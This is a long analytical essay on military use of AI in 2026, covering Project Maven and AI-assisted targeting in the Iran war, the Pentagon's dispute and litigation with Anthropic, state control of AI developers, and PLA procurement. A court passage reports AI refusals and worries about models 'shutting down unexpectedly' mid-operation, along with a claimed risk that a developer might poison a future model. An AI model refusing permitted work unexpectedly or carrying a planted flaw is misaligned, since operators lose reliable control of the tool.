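The June announcement also mentions "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means 50 million, each user sent about 31 prompts in six months, or a little more than one a week. If it means 90 million, each user sent about two a week. The average hides people who use the site all day, but it suggests that most users were trying it out in the first half of 2026.

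The user numbers also do not show what people use the site for. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one of its first uses is filling out travel forms, which saves time in a department of three million people. But the count would be the same whether users were planning the supply of an armoured division or rewording emails. The department says that GenAI.mil has cut many tasks from months to days, without saying which tasks or how it measured the change. Hegseth's strategy asks for measures of "mission impact" alongside usage, which would be much more informative.

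### Project Maven before the Iran war

Project Maven is a much better test of whether AI changes how a force fights. The Pentagon began it in April 2017 as a small experiment in tagging objects in drone footage, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it.

Google was Project Maven's original AI contractor. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work in 2018, and the company then let the contract expire. Palantir took over, and in May 2024 the Army gave it a contract worth up to 480 million dollars for the Maven Smart System. A year later, the Pentagon raised the limit to about 1.3 billion dollars.

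Drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that American forces introduced the first Maven algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, eight months after the project began. The developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. So *d₁* for a narrow tool used by special forces was about as long as for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, even though Maven's developers had to train the model themselves.

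Spreading the system through the armed forces took much longer. From 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps improved Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. By mid-2025, more than 20,000 American military personnel were using it, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, though NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* gives the date as November 2025. By the earlier date, Claude was available to Palantir's military customers for about 15 months before the Iran war, while Maven had been in use for more than eight years.

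### Speed and scale in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The total number of targets rose from over 1,000 on the first day to more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Officials familiar with a Pentagon inquiry gave Bloomberg a more modest account of AI's effect, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Republic World describes the gains from AI in military exercises.

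| Task | Before | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering targeting information, in exercises | 12 hours | under a minute | Republic World |
| Preparing lists of proposed targets | hours of staff time | minutes | Zee News |
| Getting warnings of threats to aircrews | 20 to 30 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds | The Washington Institute |

These claims each concern a different part of the work, and all come from people who run or buy the systems. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how Maven had performed. The cockpit warnings may depend more on automatic data links than on a language model.

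The first day is weaker evidence than it looks of how fast the system could find new targets. Planners had drawn up the opening list before the war, and the ships and aircraft were already in position. The later pace is a better measure. The average over 38 days was about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's total, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. That is still very fast, and Cooper said the opening was twice the size of the one against Iraq in 2003. But a pace like this also takes bombs, tankers and crews.

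By July the main limit was the supply of targets worth hitting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Cooper maintains that the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. In late November, however, Iran was still striking American forces, and few oil tankers used the Strait of Hormuz because of the danger.

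Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is a problem for both the frontier view and the fielding view, because the United States had one of the world's best models and had spent eight years building the system around it. Iran had neither, yet nine months later the United States had not won. Iran in 2026, like Berlin in 1948, shows that a large advantage in a military technology does not always produce the political result its owner wants.

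### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while other reports count at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the account below relies on anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

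The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed a wall between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football field a year later. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system from the targeting database. Some staff at Central Command relied on Maven, which combines more than 150 sources of data, to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

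Trump's order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to check targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, and this made the mistake harder to catch. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site. A UN-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

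The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly points out that no reporting shows an AI system choosing the school by itself. People fed a false record into a fast process and expected the process to correct it. When preparing a list of targets took hours, an analyst might have looked at a recent photograph, but there is little time for that when it takes minutes.

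Hegseth had described the underlying problem a few weeks earlier, in a January speech. "Too much of our data is stranded", he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His strategy gave every part of the department thirty days to list the data it held. That deadline passed about three weeks before the strike, but listing data does not move an analyst's note from one database to another.

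After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly already found some anomalies. Current AI is fairly good at comparing old records with new images, so the Pentagon could probably have had this check before the war. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. A better model would not have helped, because the problem was what the Pentagon asked its software to do.

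An earlier case went wrong in a different way. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the vehicle carried three farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third, a father of five, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was inside, and the detection gave the commander another target to worry about during the raid.

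Shabibi also studied American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians there. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so he cannot show that Maven caused the harm either.

### How much of this was Claude?

Maven combines several pieces of software. Image-recognition models find objects in video and satellite pictures. Palantir's software puts them on one map with other intelligence and the position of friendly forces. Links to command systems then turn an object into a proposed strike, with a choice of available weapons. Claude is the newest part. Officers can question it in ordinary language, which opened the system to many more people, according to Newsmax. Republic World reports that Claude also analyses intelligence, ranks targets by importance and assesses the results of strikes.

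The best evidence on how much Maven and Claude each contributed comes from exercises. Republic World reports that 20 soldiers with Maven did work that took 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. The comparison comes from an August 2024 Georgetown University study of the 18th Airborne Corps, three months before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership. If it is even roughly right, Maven had cut the number of people needed by 1,980 before Claude arrived, and Claude could have cut it by at most another 20. An exercise is easier than a war, and the 20 soldiers did only one kind of work, but most of the gain in speed probably came from years of collecting data, connecting systems and training staff.

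A defender of the frontier view could answer that no exercise required planners to rank a thousand targets in a day, and that earlier software couldn't read and weigh so much text. This may be true, but nobody has published a comparison of Maven with and without Claude. Claude's contribution to the Iran campaign could be anything from a convenient way to search Maven to the main reason a small staff could keep up with the campaign.

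The Pentagon is about to run something close to that comparison, because it has to remove Claude. Newsmax names Google, OpenAI and xAI as candidates to replace it. If one of their models can take over within a few months and the targeting staff hardly notice, then Maven, which the Pentagon controls, was the scarce part, and a rival with a slightly weaker model and an equally good system could do much the same. If the work slows down badly, Claude mattered more than the exercises suggest, and the slowdown will show how much the Pentagon depended on a company it could not command.

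## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the case for nationalising AI developers

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, but gave the Pentagon six months to find a replacement. The next day American planners used Claude to help choose the first targets in Iran. The armed forces had come to rely on a company that would not accept their terms, and disputes like this one strengthen the argument that the state should direct or own AI developers.

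### Anthropic's two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

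Anthropic allowed the Pentagon uses that it did not allow ordinary customers, including offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision.

A developer can restrict a model by training it to refuse, by adding software that blocks requests, or by writing rules into the contract. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic's usage policy was only a contractual rule. The company could not see what military users typed, so an officer could have broken the rules without Anthropic knowing. It also could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

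In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its website for commercial AI, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 made a similar clause compulsory in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill. He also argued that Congress had written the existing surveillance law before AI changed what was possible. For example, agencies can already buy location data from commercial brokers. Analysts can examine only a little of it, but a model could turn it into a file on every person in a city, and much of this surveillance might be lawful.

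Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and its negotiator, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its rules, but that officers would have had to call the company in real time to get one. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, a commander has good reason to dislike a tool whose maker might object during an operation.

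### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

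The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders needed for national defence. Lin pointed out that the two threats conflict, because using the Act would imply that Anthropic is essential to national security, while the label would imply that it is a danger to it.

It is also unclear whether the Act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. Its priority rules mainly determine which orders a company fills first. Under the regulations, a company may turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without the two restrictions. The government could have replied that it was asking for the same model with a clause deleted from the contract, a fairly strong reply because Anthropic enforced the restrictions only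 by contract. No court has settled the point, because Hegseth acted on his other threat instead.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Trump announced his order the next afternoon, before the deadline. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

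On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and in May it reached agreements with other AI companies.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and the outcome depended heavily on how Congress had worded each law.

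| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
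| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin ruled on the first law. Congress had aimed it at covert tampering, such as malicious code hidden in a component, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped this claim and argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin found no reason to suspect that, since the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while still negotiating with the company.

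Lin also found that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids. Both had attacked the company's attitude and ideology, and they acted a day after Amodei's public statement. The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without going public, but Michael's friendly email of 4 March made this hard to believe. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere, and the government won a separate claim about the limits of the president's power.

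The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI supplies in wartime, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At arguments in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

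Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. They read "manipulate" in its neutral sense of arranging or controlling something, so a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, whatever its motive. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought them irrelevant. They accepted Lin's view that the other law requires a hostile motive.

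According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited an agency whose researchers had put questions to Claude and met with refusals, and a possible military operation that, in Anthropic's view, would have broken its terms of use. Katsas called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations deeply sobering, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority saw no retaliation because the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic through years of the company's public campaigning on AI safety and excluded it only after it refused a contract term.

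Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe a different threat.

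The majority was right that a commander must know in advance what a tool will refuse to do, but its evidence fits the dispute poorly. The refusals seem to include a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The Pentagon was using a different version, and it objected to two restrictions in a contract. Other frontier developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The majority's reasoning would therefore allow the Pentagon to exclude whichever company replaces Anthropic.

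Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

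Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban on federal use and Hegseth's order against all business with the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that one government win was enough to create risks for everyone involved.

### Could the Pentagon do without Claude?

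On 20 November Michael said on television that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, Maven can now be compared with and without Claude, though nobody has published results. The Pentagon needed months and several new agreements to replace Anthropic, which it had called a threat, and it used Claude to fight a war in the meantime. Its dependence on Claude apparently lasted only until it had made the switch.

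Michael also described a broader disagreement than the court record supports. He said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. According to Lin, by the end of the talks Anthropic was insisting only on its restrictions on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Michael may have been thinking of older or commercial terms.

OpenAI, one of the obvious replacements, has similar restrictions. In July it published principles that cover its Pentagon contracts and rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's description may not match the contracts, and Amodei told his staff in February that its safeguards were "safety theater". But if the description is accurate,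 the Pentagon expelled one company over two restrictions and kept another that advertises much the same ones. The real disagreement may have been over who decides doubtful cases. OpenAI says companies should help to inform those decisions but not make them alone, which seems much closer to what Hegseth wanted.

The Pentagon could replace Claude because several American companies make comparable models. If all of them had insisted on the same two restrictions, it would have had no other supplier. This scenario is plausible, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

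Anthropic's hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, was harder to replace, and the government treated it differently. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair flaws. So the government made an exception for an unusually good model, although it enforced its terms where it had substitutes. This is some evidence for the frontier view, but it comes from a single model that OpenAI soon matched.

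The Pentagon had little leverage as a customer because Anthropic could afford to lose its business. The contract was worth at most $200 million, whereas Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The supply chain label was more threatening because it also affected other customers. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, though investors seem to have been less worried.

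### Degrees of state control

Between buying a model and owning its developer, a state has several options:

| Degree of control | What the state can do | American example | Effect on the Anthropic dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Refuse to buy unless the seller agrees | The "any lawful use" clause | Anthropic refused and lost the work |
| Compelled priority | Order a company to serve the state first | Ventilators from General Motors in 2020 | Hegseth threatened it but did not use it |
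| Embedded officials | Watch the company from inside | Federal inspectors based at every nuclear power plant | The Pentagon would have known earlier what Claude refuses to do |
| Joint project | Set the goals, the security rules and the budget | The Manhattan Project | The two sides would have agreed on permitted uses at the start |
| Ownership | Appoint the managers | General Motors after its bankruptcy in 2009 | Nobody at the company could have refused for long |

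Any measure between contract terms and state ownership is "soft" nationalisation if the state uses it to direct what the company does. The mildest version is embedding officials in the company. They might check security, watch dangerous tests and report to the government, while the company still chooses its products and customers.

Ownership and control don't always go together. In 2025 the government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on its board. That year it also took a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel. The share pays nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A president who only wanted to settle disputes like the one with Anthropic could seek a similar veto, which would cost far less than buying the company.

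The Manhattan Project was not nationalisation in the strict sense either. The government owned the plutonium plant in Washington State, but the chemical company DuPont designed and ran it for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont remained private and went back to its other business after the war. Many people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI may want only a similar arrangement, in which a private company runs a government-owned data centre.

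The government would probably need Congress's approval to take full ownership of an AI developer. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. At the price of its November listing, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of annual federal spending, and it is only one of several frontier developers.

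### Three proposals for state control

Aschenbrenner expects the state to take charge of AI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. In *Situational Awareness* he calls this "the Project". The leading researchers, a few hundred people, would move to a secure site, Congress would provide enormous sums, and the companies would join more or less voluntarily. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He presents it as a prediction more than a wish, although he plainly thinks it necessary. His main reasons are the danger of theft and his view that no private executive should command something as powerful as superintelligence.

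In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its top recommendation, a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI before China did. The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, together with the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. In the table's terms, this combines contracts with compelled priority. The companies would have kept their owners, and the government would have become a very large customer.

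The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in October 2026 and made the case for expropriation, in which the state takes a company from its owners. He comes from the opposite political direction to Aschenbrenner, since his book *Reign of Terror* is a highly critical history of the American war on terror. The case for public ownership doesn't depend on a race with China. If a technology can transform work, surveillance and war, one can argue that voters should control it and the public should receive its profits. But anyone who supports public ownership but distrusts the security agencies has to explain which part of the state would own the developer and what would stop those agencies from using it as they liked.

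### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, is very different from any of these proposals. A body that a president creates on his own authority can collect information from departments and settle disputes between them, which would be useful when the Commerce Secretary says he trusts Anthropic and the Pentagon calls it a risk. It can also advise the president on using powers he already has. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton can tell American spy agencies to pay more attention to foreign AI projects and attempts to steal American models.

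The Force cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, take over a company or cancel its terms of use. Presidents have delegated most of their powers under the Defense Production Act to department heads such as the Commerce Secretary, so Clayton would need their cooperation or an order from Trump. The accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary, so Clayton cannot enforce it.

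General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had much more power than Clayton. Within days of his appointment in September 1942, he had authority to give the project the highest wartime priority for materials. He bought land, built towns and had the Army's support. Clayton has a title and access to the president, which may matter a great deal in this administration, but their value depends on Trump's attention.

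### Would state control make AI safer?

Security is the best argument for state control, because a country can lose much of its lead if a model is stolen. A state project could vet staff, watch the building and keep its systems off the internet more strictly than most companies would choose to. However, it would not stop every spy. Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project.

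The government can also improve security without owning AI developers. Anthropic passed 18 months of vetting for its Top Secret clearance as a private company. Officials could require similar standards wherever people train the most capable models, and could share intelligence about attempted thefts. Ownership would add the power to accept the drawbacks of tighter security. Locking down a laboratory slows research and annoys customers, so a company has a strong reason to delay if its rivals don't do the same.

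Supporters of state control also appeal to democracy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good argument, because nobody elected Amodei and a general cannot run a campaign on terms that a supplier may reinterpret halfway through. If Americans want their armed forces to be able to use autonomous weapons, it would be strange for one company's terms of service to prevent it.

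Thayer's argument is much stronger for contracts than for state ownership. The Pentagon could already lawfully stop buying from Anthropic, and the company offered to help it leave. The argument also assumes that the law reflects what voters want. On surveillance, Amodei complained that Congress had never considered what AI makes possible. Congress could settle this by passing a law on which uses of AI it permits, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Without such a law, state ownership would give the decision to the president.

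The litigation shows how nationalisation could go wrong. A federal judge found that the president and the Secretary of War had punished Anthropic for its opinions, and she issued an injunction to stop them. Anthropic could sue because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced Amodei, and there would probably have been no lawsuit. Employees could still have resigned or gone to the press, and Congress could have held hearings, but these are weaker protections than an injunction.

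Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative is worse, since no constitution would bind a private executive with superintelligence. American courts, elections and military oaths have long restrained the people in charge of enormous arsenals. He would have a point if a company were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because contract law would not restrain it for long. But the same advantage would also make a president very hard to restrain. If different people control the model and the armed forces, nobody can misuse both without someone else's help. Putting one person in command of both removes that protection, and it seems unwise to give it up before anyone knows whether superintelligence is close.

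### Staff and competition

A state developer would also have to keep its researchers. Many at American AI companies were born abroad, and a Top Secret clearance normally requires American citizenship. Others would object to the work, as Google's staff objected to Maven in 2018. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures against Anthropic would discourage open professional debate about AI's risks. Since they objected to a penalty on a rival, they would probably also object to a government takeover of their own company.

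Government pay is another problem, but an arrangement like DuPont's avoids it by keeping staff on a private payroll. The Manhattan Project also recruited foreign scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who had left fascist Europe, but in 1943 a physicist who wanted to work on an atomic bomb against Hitler had few better places to go. An AI researcher in 2026 can join another company, start one or move to London, unless the government takes over the whole industry and persuades its allies to do the same.

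Competition has been good for the Pentagon, which could turn to other developers when Anthropic refused its terms. If the government merged the frontier developers into one project, no supplier could refuse its terms, but it would also have no other supplier to turn to if the project failed. A mistake in the project's research plan would then set back the whole country.

The one real advantage of a merger is that a single project could put most of the country's chips behind its best idea, whereas the companies now divide the chips and repeat much of the same work. This advantage matters most if the frontier view is right and a few months at the critical moment decide the outcome. If leads are short and copying is easy, a country probably does better with several developers trying different things.

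### Would it get models to soldiers faster?

Nationalisation could shorten *d₁*, the time from a finished model to military use. According to Anthropic's petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. The talks collapsed five months later. With a state-owned developer, the Pentagon would have avoided both the talks and the months needed to find a replacement. The developer might also let military testers see a model before release, so security checks could start earlier.

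Most of the other work, from security checks to training officers, would remain. The Pentagon took months to approve ChatGPT after OpenAI agreed to its terms. The note that might have prevented the Minab school strike was in a database that the Pentagon already owned.

Against the time saved, one has to set any slowdown in research. Suppose state ownership saves *s* months of negotiation and slows the developer's progress by a fraction *r*, while the rival keeps its pace. After *t* months the net gain in the field is

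*s* − *r* × *t*.

With *s* = 5 and a slowdown of 10 per cent, the gain disappears after 50 months. If departing staff and new rules slow research by a quarter, it disappears after 20. Aschenbrenner would answer that *r* is negative, because the state could provide far more money, electricity and chips than any company can raise. He could be right about electricity, since the government can speed up permits for power plants and grid connections. His argument about money is weaker, because investors have just given a single developer more than $80 billion in one listing.

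The Pentagon could save much of the same time for less money. It could agree on prohibited uses before it builds a model into its systems, name the official who decides doubtful cases, and keep a second supplier's model installed and tested. The second model costs money every year and looks wasteful until a supplier refuses, goes bankrupt or has its model stolen. In February 2026, the Pentagon had to ask for six months to replace Claude.

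## How the Chinese military obtains AI from civilian firms

Many Americans assume that if a supplier refused Beijing's terms, Beijing could replace it in less than six months. China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", according to The Cipher Brief, whereas the United States "has to pass a bill first". The policy behind this claim is military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian companies, universities and research institutes also serve military needs. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its tenders, so outsiders can compare the policy with what the PLA tries to buy.

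### Laws, money and party pressure

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged the state arms industry to make civilian goods, mainly to help the economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) recounts that Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007 and that Xi Jinping has since used it mostly to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, for unclear reasons, but its goals have stayed the same.

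Xi created a Communist Party commission for military-civil fusion in 2017 and chairs it. Other bodies do most of the daily work. The industry ministry oversees the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities that do research for the PLA. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, has a department that buys equipment. Provincial governments invest in suppliers, and some cities have fusion industrial parks.

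The law Americans cite most often is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. The Federalist (2025), a partisan American outlet, quotes the Department of Homeland Security's view that the law "compels all PRC firms and entities" to help the state. But because the law concerns intelligence work, it is a strong basis for demanding a company's data and a weak one for ordering its engineers to design a drone swarm. A 2010 mobilisation law goes further by letting the state requisition private property, but only after the government declares a mobilisation.

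Party pressure probably matters more than either law. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, less than two weeks after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. Five months later they fined his other company, Alibaba, $2.8 billion. A Chinese executive who remembers this is unlikely to fight the government in court as Anthropic did.

The financial incentives for firms to supply the military are mostly rewards. Registered military suppliers get subsidies and prestige. A firm that performs well on a public contract may be invited to bid for unpublished ones, which can be more profitable than civilian sales. These rewards suggest that the PLA cannot get everything it wants by giving orders.

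### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and his co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including drones, simulators and data processing as well as language models. They identified 1,560 winners and studied the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parent organisations.

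| Type of supplier | Organisations | Share of contracts | Share of published value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 26% | 63% | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | about 26% | 11% | $161,000 |
| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | about 48% | 26% | $170,000 |

The study gives 764 contracts for the private firms and 423 for the universities and institutes. The figure of about 410 for state-owned firms is an estimate based on their average contract value and the share of their notices that gave a price.

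The private firms, two thirds of them founded after 2010, won the most contracts, but state firms received most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state firms or defence-linked research institutions. iFlytek Digital, which sells speech recognition and translation, was the only private firm to win at least 20 contracts.

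The 2,090 notices that included a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, less than half the limit on Palantir's contract for Maven. The true total is certainly higher, because the PLA does not publish its classified contracts. State firms probably do more of the secret work, so the private share of the PLA's total AI spending is probably lower than the table suggests. The table also leaves out about 1,200 organisations that won only one contract, which the study did not categorise.

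McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about themselves, so "private" is a loose term here. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, counts as private, but its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two provincial-level governments invested in it. It sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the first known cases of a firm that is not state-owned supplying the PLA with a complete military system, and military-civil fusion is meant to produce more.

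It is unclear whether the policy caused the growth in private suppliers, because China's whole technology industry grew in the same years. McFaul and colleagues add that newcomers still face high barriers and that state firms remain protected from competition for major weapons. But the notices do show that in peacetime the PLA usually gets civilian AI by advertising contracts, taking bids from companies and picking a winner. At least 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts.

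### Does the PLA use DeepSeek?

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and military buyers soon began asking for it by name. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's procurement site carries around 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny fraction of the total.

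McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a Chinese military unit that wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted it for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles or for propaganda. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that a US congressional investigation found an October 2024 notice seeking models from another Chinese developer, Zhipu, for a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

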